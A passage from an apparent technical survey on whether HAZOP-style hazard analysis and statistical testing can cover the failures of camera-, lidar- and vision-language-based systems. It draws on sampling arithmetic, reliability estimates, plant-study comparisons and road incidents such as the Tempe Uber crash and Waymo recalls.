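Robustness also depends on how a detector combines its sensors. CMT was the most robust detector in both *MultiCorrupt* and *MSC-Bench*, which Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute partly to training in which one sensor's data was sometimes missing. The detector that scored best on undamaged data in *MSC-Bench* was not the most robust. The effect of a joint fault measured on one detector may therefore not hold for another.

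Some recent work still concentrates on faults in one sensor. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) describes tests that corrupt all six camera images but leave the lidar data clean, and tests that do the reverse. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) presents a fusion method for when one of the two sensors is missing or corrupted. Engineers need such methods, but success in these tests is weak evidence of how a car will perform in snow that affects both sensors.

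### Predicting joint failures from single tests

In each of these experiments, deviations that looked harmless or minor alone caused a failure or a much larger loss when combined. A record of passes and failures is therefore not enough to predict joint failures, and testers can do better if they also record how close the model came to failing.

Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, measured this for models that process pictures and text. They ran four versions of each input: the original, one with only the picture changed, one with only the text changed, and one with both. They counted a joint failure only if the model handled the other three correctly. For models that expose their internal scores, they then calculated a margin, the score of the correct answer minus that of the wrong answer the model gave to the joint input. If the two effects simply add up, the joint margin is:

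predicted margin = margin with picture changed + margin with text changed − original margin

If the original margin is 3 and each change by itself lowers it to 1, the predicted margin for the combination is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the model should fail on the combination even though it passes both single tests. If each change lowers the margin only to 2, the predicted margin is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and the model should pass, so a failure would mean that the two changes interact.

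Duan and colleagues classified 84,768 joint failures this way. The sum of the single effects predicted 83.5% of them, and the other 16.5% were interactions. The share of interactions was highest, at 21% to 23%, when models had to judge whether a statement about a pair of pictures was true.

These figures may overstate how useful single tests are. Duan and colleagues started from failures, so they do not report how often the sum predicts a failure that never happens. Such false alarms may be common, because the joint effect was usually milder than the sum. A team with access to the model's scores would still have reason to test the combinations with the lowest predicted margins first.

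A model can also fail at a smaller deviation in one input when another input deviates too. Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026), in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, asked four models to draw boxes around named objects. They searched automatically for small changes to the picture, the instruction or both that made the models fail. Changing both caused failures about as often as changing only the instruction, but needed significantly smaller edits to the instruction in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and scene type.

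In tests on pictures of a single object, changing only the picture made Qwen3-VL fail in 5% of cases, changing only the text in 94%, and changing both in 90%. When both changed, the average text edit was about a third smaller than when only the text changed, and the picture also stayed closer to the original. A limit on spelling errors set using clean pictures would therefore be too high for blurred ones. People also found some of the altered inputs hard. They could understand the task well enough to attempt it in 60% to 76% of their assessments.

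Testers also cannot always assume that the correct answer stays the same when two changes are combined. In 8.3% of the possible joint failures that Duan and colleagues checked, neither change altered the correct answer by itself, but the two together did. Suppose a picture shows three dogs and the statement reads "there are at least two dogs". Either removing one dog or changing "two" to "three" leaves the statement true, but doing both makes it false, so a model that answers "false" is correct.

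## Sampling by frequency and searching by risk

A team that can examine only some of the possible deviations can rank them by risk and start with the highest, sample test inputs in proportion to how often they will occur in use, or search for failures directly. Ranking gives the team an order of work, and searching gives it a list of failures. Only sampling by frequency lets the team estimate the failure rate on inputs it did not examine, and only if future use resembles the sample.

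### Ranking by severity, exposure and controllability

Car makers rank hazards with three ratings from ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard for hazards caused by faults. Severity runs from 1 (light or moderate injuries) to 3 (injuries that people may not survive). Exposure runs from 1 to 4 and describes how often the car is in the relevant situation. A 3 means 1% to 10% of driving time, and a 4 means more than 10%. Controllability runs from 1 to 3, and a 3 means fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm.

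The standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A sum of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, and 10 gives D, which has the strictest requirements. For sums below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

A team can use these ratings for visual deviations. The ratings below are assumptions for a motorway assistant whose driver has to watch the road.

| Deviation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
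|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray hides a slower vehicle ahead | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | C |
| Low sun hides the lane markings | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | B |
| The car brakes for the shadow of a bridge | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | B |
| Worn markings make the car wander | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | A |
| An overturned lorry blocks the road | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | None |

The lorry comes last, below a deviation that causes minor injuries at worst, and a team short of time would drop it. Suppose a driver meets such a lorry once in 50 years. A fleet of a million cars would then meet 20,000 a year. If the detector misses every one and 10% of drivers fail to brake in time, there would be 2,000 collisions a year. Sorting by severity first and using the other ratings only to break ties is safer, and would move the lorry up to third place.

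Exposure ratings also fall when a team describes conditions more finely. If the 1,048,576 combinations of ten four-valued parameters were equally common, each would make up about 0.0001% of driving. A team that dropped every combination below 1% would drop all of them, and with them all driving. Teams should therefore rate the exposure of broad conditions such as rain, not of each combination.

Controllability is little help for a driverless car, because nobody inside can take over. For any system, the ranking covers only deviations that someone has already listed.

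### Weighting inputs by how often they occur

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which looks for failures, from assessment testing, which estimates how often they will occur. They use HAZOP to set the target for the assessment. They identify hazards with guidewords, link causes to consequences in chains of events, and turn the chains into a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure. They then work down the tree from a tolerable accident rate to find the error rate the model is allowed to have.

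To estimate the actual error rate, they need the operational profile, a probability distribution that describes how often each possible input occurs in use. They divide the input space into small regions and use the same kind of weighted sum as the earlier one for missed pedestrians:

P(error) = Σ *w*ᵢ × *e*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the share of future inputs that fall in region *i*, and *e*ᵢ is the share of inputs in that region that the model gets wrong. The regions are much smaller than the cells defined earlier, such as all pictures of a pedestrian in rain. Each region holds only an image and its slightly altered copies. Dong and colleagues assume that all inputs in a region have the same correct label, but the model may get some right and others wrong. They therefore do not need the uniform behaviour that Hamlet and Taylor found so hard to establish.

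Their first example has inputs with only two coordinates, each between 0 and 1. The procedure has four steps:

1. They measure the smallest distance between two points with different labels, which is about 0.004, and divide the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 regions of that width.
2. They estimate each region's share of future inputs from the density of the collected points.
3. They draw random points in each region and count the model's errors.
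4. They multiply each region's error rate by its share and add up the results.

Step 3 requires the correct label, which is unknown in regions without collected points. Dong and colleagues choose the label there by a vote among the model's own predictions, assuming the model does better than guessing. This probably makes the model look too good. If the collected points represent future use, the error rate on held-out test points should estimate the same probability as the formula, but that error rate was higher than the formula's result on all three artificial datasets.

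| Dataset | Regions | Errors on test points | Estimated probability of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.52% |

The gap is nearly tenfold for the sparse data and much smaller for the dense data, as expected if empty regions cause it. When the model is wrong throughout an empty region, its wrong answers outvote the correct one, so the method counts no errors.

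The published upper limits also look too low. For the first example, the limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. These figures fit adding 1.96 times the variance to the estimate, but the paper's formula uses the square root of the variance. If the published variance is right, the limit should be about 0.9%.

Images have far too many regions for this procedure. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, even two brightness ranges per pixel would give 2^784 regions, or about 10^236. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into a short list of features, estimate from these features how common each kind of image is, and examine a random selection of regions around the images they have. With small colour photographs, examining each region took 6.74 seconds, so 10,000 regions would take about 19 hours. Regions far from every collected image cannot be selected, so the result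 does not cover them.

Even a perfect estimate holds only for one operational profile. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night. If 10% of encounters happen at night, it misses 0.29% overall. If a delivery company then uses the unchanged detector on a service where half the encounters happen at night, it misses 1.05%, more than three times the earlier rate. Dong and colleagues concede that training data often does not match the operational profile, because developers collect similar numbers of examples of every class.

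### A target for missed obstacles on the railway

For driverless freight trains, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) gives a tolerable rate of 10^−7 per hour for missing an obstacle on the track. Published error rates suggest that image classifiers miss at least 2% of obstacles, so a single camera with a single network falls far short of the target.

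Gleirscher and colleagues propose six channels in three pairs. In each pair, a neural network and a conventional image-processing program examine the track separately, and the pair reports an obstacle if either finds one. The train brakes unless all three pairs agree that the track is clear. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles independently, a pair misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%. With two obstacles or badly degraded images a day, the whole system fails at a rate of:

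2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10^−10 per hour

This is nearly 300 times better than the target, but only if the channels fail independently. If all six missed the same one obstacle in every 830,000, those shared misses alone would account for all the misses the target allows. To rule out a shared miss rate that high with 95% confidence, testers would need about 2.5 million randomly chosen obstacles without a single shared miss.

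Gleirscher and colleagues suggest a less demanding check, which tests statistically whether the two channels in a pair base their decisions on the same pixels. If they do, engineers retrain the network. Passing this test is weak evidence of independence, because two channels can rely on different parts of a snow-covered tree and both miss it, just as a camera and a lidar can both fail in heavy snow.

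### How many images it takes to meet every class

The remaining task is to show that a channel's error rate is low enough. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) first consider plain random sampling. To estimate an error rate of about 4% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 99.9% confidence, a tester needs 367,702 labelled images. They object that images that look different to people may exercise the same parts of the network, so the sample may leave some of its behaviour untested.

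They therefore divide the images by what the network does with them. A classification cluster contains all images with the same combination of correct answer and network output, such as "obstacle present, none reported". Each cluster consists of equivalence classes, and two images belong to the same class if gradual changes can turn one into the other without changing the network's classification. This method involves looking inside the network, just as Hamlet and Taylor's tester would have had to look inside the program to know that a class was uniform. People still have to label the images, since the network gives the same output for an empty track and a missed obstacle.

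The question is then how many random images a tester needs to meet every class at least once. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after people who collect a set of coupons from packets of unknown content. If there are *n* equally common classes and the tester has already met *k* of them, the next image is new with probability (*n* − *k*)/*n*, so the next new class takes *n*/(*n* − *k*) images on average. Adding up these waits gives:

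*E* = *n* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

For ten classes, that is about 29 images. The last class alone takes ten of them on average.

When the classes are not equally common, suppose that images arrive at random, one per second on average. After *x* seconds, a class with probability *p*ᵢ is still missing with probability e^(−*p*ᵢ*x*). Multiplying the chances that each class has appeared gives the probability that the collection is complete. The expected wait is the probability that it is still incomplete, added up over time:

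*E* = ∫₀^∞ (1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − e^(−*p*ᵢ*x*))) d*x*

Peleska and colleagues had no public collection of real railway obstacles, so they invented the figures for their example. They assume ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, giving 10 + 45 = 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms, which makes 330 classes in total. Missed obstacles make up 2% of the images and false alarms another 2%, so each class has a probability of 1 in 8,250. Two large clusters of correct answers bring the total to 332 groups.

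The formula gives 52,617 images. The 330 rare classes account for nearly all of this, because 8,250 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/330) comes to the same number.

This is an average, and a batch of that size would include every class only 57% of the time. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 72,000 images. Peleska and colleagues use batches of 90,000, which include every class more than 99% of the time, and they test five batches, or 450,000 images. From the differences between batches, they calculate with 99.9% confidence that the network misses an obstacle in at most about 2.1% of images.

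They compare testing by classes at an error rate of 2% with plain sampling at 4%, which needs 367,702 images, and consider the effort similar. At 2%, plain sampling needs only about 188,000 images, so testing by classes takes more than twice as many.

The number of classes matters even more. If each combination had 300 classes of each kind instead of three, the expected number of images would rise from about 53,000 to about 9 million. The method is practical only if real networks have few classes. The example here is invented, so it is not evidence that they do.

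### Classes that nobody has met

A tester who has seen every known class may still have missed an unknown one. Suppose none of the 450,000 images falls outside the known classes. If unknown classes made up one image in 100,000, the chance of this would be e^(−4.5), or about 1%. The tester can therefore say with about 99% confidence that unknown classes are rarer than one image in 100,000. Peleska and colleagues reach the same limit by simulation.

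Neither a ranking nor a covering array can supply this kind of statement, because it concerns inputs that nobody examined. It requires the images to be independent random draws from what the trains will encounter. Peleska and colleagues expect to need many artificially altered images to reach such numbers, but 450,000 variants of a few thousand photographs would not be independent draws.

They also treat a class this rare as negligible, which it is compared with one channel's error rate of 2%. But if all six channels missed a class that made up one in 100,000 obstacles, the trains would miss about 8 × 10^−7 obstacles per hour, eight times the tolerable rate.

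The same calculation works for driving scenes. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to sort three-second recordings of German motorway traffic into categories. It then estimates how many recordings a dataset needs for 95% confidence that it contains every known category and one hypothetical unseen category, using 100,000 simulated collections for each estimate.

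| Known categories | Unseen category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

In the last column, the number of known categories hardly matters because the unseen category is so much rarer that the tester spends nearly all the time waiting for it. Finding at least one example of a category with probability *p* takes about 3/*p* samples at 95% confidence. In the first column, the jump from 3,853 to 29,986 probably comes from known categories that appear only once in the data, since these are rarer than the unseen one.

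Roßberg and colleagues had 9,841 recordings for training, enough for only the smallest requirement in the table. They also balanced the data so that a third of the recordings came before a lane change to the left, a third before one to the right, and a third before neither. Real traffic does not have these proportions, so their confidence levels do not apply to real driving.

A more basic problem is recognising a new category when it appears. The network assigns each recording to the nearest known category, so it would put an unfamiliar scene in one of these unless someone also checked how well the scene fitted. The recordings contain only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so a pedestrian on the hard shoulder or a patch of ice would show up only in how the vehicles moved.

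Roßberg and colleagues know of no reliable measure for choosing the number of categories. With fewer categories, a dataset becomes complete sooner, but the scenes within each category are less alike. A developer could therefore make a dataset "complete" by merging categories, without recording more traffic.

### Steering a simulator towards failures

Random sampling finds rare failures slowly. If one simulated scene in 10,000 ends in a collision, 200 random scenes have a 2% chance of including one. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), testers of whole driving systems usually generate critical scenarios that lead to failures, mostly in simulators because tests with real cars are expensive.

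A search needs a score for how close each scene came to a failure, such as the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian. The program simulates some scenes, keeps those with the smallest gaps, changes them slightly and simulates them again. If the gap shrinks from three metres to one when the pedestrian starts walking half a second earlier, the program tries an even earlier start. Tuncali and colleagues ran this kind of search starting from a covering array, and it beat random choice.

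The search depends on near misses lying close to failures. A detector that mistakes a photograph on the back of a bus for a person may show no sign of the error in slightly different scenes, so the program has nothing to guide it to the failure. The search may also return the same failure many times, such as a hundred collisions with a white car in slightly different positions, which are all one problem for the engineers to fix.

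A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. There may have been nothing to find, or the program may have looked in the wrong place, and the result cannot be used to estimate a probability. A successful search does not give a failure rate either, because the program chose the scenes for being dangerous.

Testers can get a rate if they control how often they choose each condition. Suppose heavy rain at night makes up 1% of driving, but a tester devotes 500 of 1,000 simulations to it and sees 20 failures there and one in the other 500. The raw failure rate is 2.1%. Weighting each condition by its real frequency gives:

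0.01 × 20/500 + 0.99 × 1/500 ≈ 0.24%

The tester learns a lot about the dangerous condition and still gets an estimate for all driving. According to Dong and colleagues, a test selection method by Guerriero and others works on this principle. It uses signs of likely misclassification to choose inputs while keeping the accuracy estimate unbiased. Testers still need to know how common the condition is, and simulated rain has to affect the detector as real rain does.

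### Finding groups of images with many errors

Engineers who have a large set of labelled images can search it for failures instead of using a simulator. They run the model on all the images, use another network to convert each image into a list of features, and group images with similar features. They pick out the groups with the highest error rates and look for what the images in each one have in common.

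Suppose a detector is tested on 10,000 pictures of pedestrians and misses 5% of them overall, but 40% of the 100 with umbrellas. An engineer who looks at 50 random pictures will probably see no umbrellas. A program that groups the umbrella pictures shows the engineer 40 misses at once. Errors can be concentrated enough for such grouping to help. In Wan and Wang's experiment, the combinations on which other models had failed most often exposed nearly twice as many vulnerable questions as random combinations did.

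Some groups have high error rates only by chance. If a program forms 1,000 groups of 20 images and the true error rate is 5% in every one, about 16 groups will have error rates of 20% or more. People are good at finding something that 20 images have in common, so they may well invent an explanation for the errors. Engineers should collect new images that share the suspected feature and check whether the error rate stays high.

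The HAZOP team can turn a confirmed group into a new parameter that its guidewords may have missed. For "pedestrian carries an umbrella", "more" can mean a larger umbrella, and "other than" can mean a parasol or a cardboard box held overhead. The team can then rate the problem's severity and estimate how often it occurs. But the team will not find the problem this way if all the pictures were taken in dry weather.

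## What guideword studies have missed: plant reviews and road incidents

A team can find out what its analysis missed only by comparing it with an independent source, such as another team's list or later accidents. Safety engineers have made such comparisons in process plants since the early 1980s, so plants offer the best evidence of how much a HAZOP misses even when the list of parameters is short. For cars that rely on cameras, the evidence is mostly individual crashes and recalls.

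### Two teams with the same specification

In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) used a competition for a British defence contract as an experiment. Two contractors each listed the hazards of the equipment they proposed to build for a land vehicle. They worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, used HAZOP along with checklists and past experience, and spent almost the same amount of time on three related safety tasks (344 and 350 hours). Independent safety auditors matched the two lists halfway through the assessment phase and again at its end.

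| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on contractor 1's list | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards on contractor 2's list | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Hazards on at least one list | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total, including hazards on neither list | 67.5 | 46.9 |

The last row uses the method described earlier, which ecologists use to count animals. By that estimate, the contractors had found 67% and 49% of the hazards at the halfway point, and 85% and 88% at the end. The hazards that only one contractor listed include excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation, which seem obvious in hindsight.

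Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between the two designs. A different auditor matched the lists the second time and may have been more generous, which could explain some of the improvement. Matching takes judgement. For example, one contractor wrote "human error" where the other listed stress, poor training and poor manuals separately. The final estimate is that less than one hazard is missing from both lists. This is probably too low, because similar teams following the same standard tend to overlook the same hazards.

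The contractors also disagreed about how serious some hazards were. They gave 23 of the 35 shared hazards the same severity, but in two cases one contractor's rating was "negligible" and the other's "catastrophic". Design differences, such as one contractor's use of more toxic materials, explained most of the large gaps, but two competent teams can still agree that a hazard exists and give it very different priority.

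In Finland, Jouko Suokas had already measured how well HAZOP works. Suokas, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, his dissertation of 1985, compared parallel analyses of the same object, then checked HAZOP against other methods and against real accidents. His measures were:

- reliability, the share of all hazards found in the experiment that one team found
- coverage, the share of the hazards within HAZOP's scope that it found
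- validity, the share of the hazards in accident reports that it found

Caseley and colleagues report that Suokas found 89% coverage and 71% validity for HAZOP. Reliability for hazards reached 100% in only one of three studies, and it fell as low as 50% when Suokas counted deviations and permanent weaknesses of the plant. Even for a plant, then, teams can agree on the hazards but list different causes. Suokas attributes many of the omissions to the search procedure, which he considers closer to a rule of thumb than to an algorithm.

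### A distillation unit analysed again

*Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) follows a small Danish chemical plant from design to start-up. It defines completeness as the share of potential sources of risk that an analysis finds, and discrimination as the share of its findings that turn out to be real. A team can raise completeness by listing everything imaginable, but this lowers discrimination.

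The team first ran a HAZOP on a reactor that the company never built, then on the distillation unit that it did build. Both designs had a kettle, a column, a condenser and two receivers. For this shared equipment, the team recorded nine disturbances and two design changes in the first analysis, and 19 disturbances and 12 design changes in the second. The main difference in procedure was a printed list of common causes, which the team had compiled from the earlier tables. Taylor and colleagues think the list stimulated people's imagination late in a long session, when patience runs low.

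The list was probably not the only reason for the improvement, because the team had also practised on similar equipment. But the team that found the nine disturbances had standard parameters and the drawings, and it still missed at least ten more.

After the HAZOP, the team analysed the operating procedure step by step, asking what would happen if an operator acted too early, too late or on the wrong object. This led to 23 more changes. The team still overlooked one dangerous action because it had not analysed the steps for recovering from a fault. Engineers added some safety equipment only during start-up checks because they had missed the need for it in the original analysis.

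Computers could in principle fill such gaps. Drawing on over 30 years of experience and several full-scale trials, Taylor (2017) reports in *Automated HAZOP revisited* that automated tools significantly improve a HAZOP when teams use them alongside the manual method. But Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks*, cite one automated system for which experts judged only about 10% to 30% of the scenarios correct and useful. An image offers far more scenarios than a plant, so a tool with the same hit rate would overwhelm the team with false leads.

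### Comparing analyses with accidents

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a database. They judged which contributing factors an analysis of the whole plant would have identified. The study covered HAZOP and three other methods, so the results do not measure HAZOP alone.

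| Where the contributing factor lay | Share identified |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 66% |
| Human actions | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All factors | 55% |

The hardest factors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misdiagnosis of the state of the process. An operator's misdiagnosis is comparable to a faulty world model in a car.

The evaluators already knew what had gone wrong when they decided whether an analysis would have found it. Hindsight makes a vague entry look like a prediction, so 55% may be too high. A stricter test would give tables that teams had completed before the incidents to judges who did not know which incidents had happened.

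Accident records can also make a good analysis look bad, because they omit the accidents it prevented. Suppose a team lists 90 of 100 equally dangerous hazards, and its safeguards prevent 95% of the accidents that the listed hazards would have caused. For every 10 accidents from unlisted hazards, there would be 4.5 from listed ones. About 69% of the recorded accidents would therefore come from the 10% of hazards the team missed.

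*Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (Duguid, 2008) classified 1,000 major incidents and found that the HAZOP was absent or unsatisfactory in 38% of them. The share fell from 60% before 1970 to 27% for 2000 to 2005. These figures combine plants that did a poor study with plants that did none, which weakens them as evidence about HAZOP. Few plants in the earliest group could have used HAZOP, which was still new in 1970.

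In the petroleum industry, the share fell from 40% to 15% after the 1970s, while in the chemical industry it barely changed, from 45% to 43%. Duguid takes the contrast as a sign of how effective HAZOP can be. He also estimates that an adequate HAZOP would have caught 70% of the design errors in his database, but no team tested this.

### Why plant teams miss deviations

Teams often study only normal operation, which in the terms used for driving means they leave out contexts. Duguid found that 45% of the incidents happened at other times, such as start-up, shutdown and maintenance. The Process Improvement Institute puts the figure for major accidents at 70% to 80%, and says that when its HAZOPs missed a scenario, the client had usually declined to include these phases.

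Other omissions come from the way a company organises the work. Primatech warns that teams may miss scenarios when they combine pipes and vessels into large nodes to save time. Pasman and Rogers recommend half-day sessions because people tire. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, holds the study leader responsible for the study's quality, but adds that failings in the wider organisation can compromise the result. Pasman and Rogers also summarise a critique by the process-safety specialist Paul Baybutt, who identified many kinds of weakness in the method. They conclude that even after much effort, a team cannot be sure it has found every important scenario.

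Joint deviations, by contrast, are missing because teams exclude them on purpose. In the Danish study, the plant had to remain safe after any single equipment failure or operating error. The team considered double failures only where it judged the probability of failure especially high, or where an operator's error and a failed interlock (a device that blocks an unsafe action) would lead directly to danger. If the magazine *Inspektor* is right that multiple failures cause most plant disasters, this rule excludes many of their causes.

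A gap a team has chosen is still easier to manage than one it does not know about. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, wants analysts to know which types of hazard they have not investigated. A team can meet this standard by writing "we did not examine pairs" at the top of its table. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that the problem is deeper, because the assumptions about accidents behind HAZOP and similar tools are no longer complete for systems that depend heavily on computers.

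### Unlisted and unheeded deviations

The Process Improvement Institute claims that when a HAZOP is done well, the accidents that still occur appear in the HAZOP report. The firm sells HAZOP studies and gives no data, but its claim suggests a kind of failure that a longer list would not prevent. A deviation is unlisted if no entry is specific enough to suggest a test or a safeguard. It is unheeded if such an entry exists but the team dismissed it, ranked it too low, or never made the necessary change.

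A HAZOP entry can easily go unheeded at a plant. Pasman and Rogers report that operators usually know little about their own plant's HAZOP and sometimes have no access to it. Duguid's proposed annual safety audit therefore includes checking whether the company has carried out the actions from earlier HAZOPs or documented its reasons for not doing so.

More parameters, a better ontology or a stronger covering array can help a study list deviations it would otherwise miss. When a study lists a deviation but the company doesn't act on it, the company needs to set better priorities and have someone follow up the actions, and a longer list could make both harder.

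### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

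Molloy and McDermid cite the crash as a case in which misclassifying an object led to a wrong prediction of its path. Three of their guidewords describe it almost exactly: "other than" for the wrong class, "intermittent" for the changing class and "late" for the delay. But they published the guidewords four years after the crash and knew about it, so the fit does not show that the guidewords would have predicted it.

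SHARD, a guideword method from the 1990s, could have helped. A team could have applied its guidewords "late" and "value" to the object class that one part of the software passes to another. Asking what happens when the class changes might have revealed that the software discarded the object's history, without the team having to imagine a woman with a bicycle or any other particular image.

The NTSB found that the software's design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing. A pairwise suite with columns for lighting and crossing place would have paired darkness with "away from a crossing" only if someone had included that value. An ontology would also have covered such pedestrians only if someone had included them. Engineers who assumed that pedestrians use crossings could have left the value out and still reached 100% coverage. The situation was foreseeable, since the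 simulated street that Tuncali and colleagues described in the same year has a jaywalker.

Other factors in the crash were known but not heeded. Uber knew that its software raised false alarms, so it had programmed the car to wait one second before emergency braking. At the speed it was going, the car travelled about 19 metres in a second. Uber relied on the operator to step in, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

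The crash therefore combined late recognition with an inattentive operator. These two failures were not independent, although a plant team might have set the pair aside as double jeopardy. People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, so the role Uber gave the operator made her inattention more likely.

### The moon as an amber light

In 2021, a Tesla driver posted a video in which the car's display showed a low, yellow moon as an amber traffic light, and complained that the car kept slowing down. The video comes from a customer, not an official investigation, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often.

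In hindsight, the error easily fits the guideword "as well as" in the York table, or "other than" applied to a light source in CV-HAZOP. Both entries are too broad to lead an analyst to test with the moon, so the error counts as unlisted under the definition above.

A team that had thought of the moon might still have ignored it. On the car makers' scale, the team could reasonably rate the error as severity 2, exposure 2 (a yellow moon straight ahead is rare) and controllability 2, because the driver can press the accelerator. The sum of 6 requires no special safety measures. If the team instead rated "the car slows down for a false traffic light", its exposure rating would have to include every lamp, sign and reflection that could cause the error. With an exposure of 4, the sum would be 8, or level B. The broader entry is therefore more likely to lead to a safeguard, such as the map check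 mentioned earlier.

### Gates, chains and school buses

In May 2025, the American robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 driverless cars because they could run into chains, gates and similar barriers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had been investigating such collisions for a year. The recall covers 16 collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which injured anyone.

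General lists already had a category that covered a chain across a driveway. The Bristol researchers' 2014 classification, for example, includes linear obstacles such as cables. A pairwise test suite would have included the chain only if chains were among its listed obstacles. It is not public whether Waymo's engineers had listed chains before the first collision, but afterwards they had at least an incident report. Later collisions therefore cannot be attributed to an unlisted hazard, although some may have happened while engineers were working on a solution.

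The ranking may explain part of the delay, because a slow car that hits a gate causes little harm and an entry for it would rank far below one for a missed pedestrian. The public record is also selective. American rules require companies to report certain crashes, but there is no crash to report when a car detects a chain late and stops just in time.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. This situation was certainly on the list, since American traffic law requires drivers to stop for such a bus, but a combination of circumstances may have been missing. In an Atlanta case that had led to an investigation, Waymo said the bus was partly blocking the driveway the car was leaving, and that the car could not see the lights or the stop sign from there. A test with a clearly visible bus would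 not have revealed the problem.

The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars continued to pass its buses after a software update. To catch a case like this, a HAZOP worksheet would need to record whether each action worked, as well as who was responsible for it.

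## Whether the reduced analysis is still systematic

The omissions in plant studies and on the road cast doubt on whether HAZOP is systematic, as most descriptions say it is. IEC, for example, calls the method "structured and systematic". People who apply it to images, text and sensor data still call it systematic, although they examine a far smaller share of the possible deviations. Whether the word still fits depends on which of four meanings they have in mind.

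### Four meanings of "systematic"

- Procedure: the team states its steps in advance and applies them to every item on its list.
- Record: a reader can find out which items the team examined, which it dismissed and why.
- Agreement: a second competent team, working independently, would reach much the same results.
- Completeness: the analysis covers every hazard that exists in the world, including those that nobody on the team has met.

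An auditor can check the first two from the team's worksheets, but checking agreement takes a second team. Nobody can check completeness directly, because that would require a list of every hazard.

An analysis can satisfy the first three meanings and still fail the fourth, completeness. Two teams may agree only because they learned from the same standard and share its gaps, so their agreement does not prove that either team found every hazard. But if one team lists a genuine hazard that the other lacks, the other team's list is incomplete.

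The table applies the four meanings to the main ways of reducing the analysis.

| Reduction | Procedure | Record | Agreement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic parameters | Yes, once the list exists, but no rule generates the list | Yes, every pairing has its own row | Unknown, because the CV-HAZOP experts published only their merged answers | No, a feature that nobody named has no row |
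| Ontologies | Partly: the team visits every category but supplies the items from its own knowledge | Partly: "none" beside a category does not reveal how long the team searched | Doubtful: researchers already put weather and traffic signs in different layers | Only in name, through categories such as "other" |
| Covering arrays | Yes, and software can check it | Yes, if the testers publish their constraints | Yes for coverage, if testers use the same parameters, values, constraints and strength | No, only combinations of up to *t* listed values |
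| Risk ranking | Yes, every deviation gets the same kinds of rating | Yes, if low-ranked deviations stay in the table | Doubtful: two defence contractors rated a third of their shared hazards differently | No, it only sorts deviations that someone has listed |

Covering arrays do best and are the only method with a mathematical guarantee. But someone must choose the parameters and values before testers can build an array, and the guarantee covers only those choices. Two arrays with the same guarantee can also find different failures, and Wan and Wang's arrays missed, on average, nearly half of the questions on which the two Qwen models had a joint failure.

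If a team ranks deviations by risk and deletes the lowest-ranked ones, a later reader cannot tell whether the team judged a missing hazard minor or never considered it.

Random sampling from real use comes closest to the fourth meaning, although it does not shorten the list. It can put an upper bound on how common the missing hazards are, but it cannot identify them.

### The case for keeping the word

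A plant HAZOP is also complete only relative to its drawing and its list of parameters. IEC describes HAZOP as a technique for examining "a defined system", so someone must first define the system and choose its parameters. Even with both in place, the Danish distillation team overlooked disturbances that it found the second time, yet engineers still call such studies systematic.

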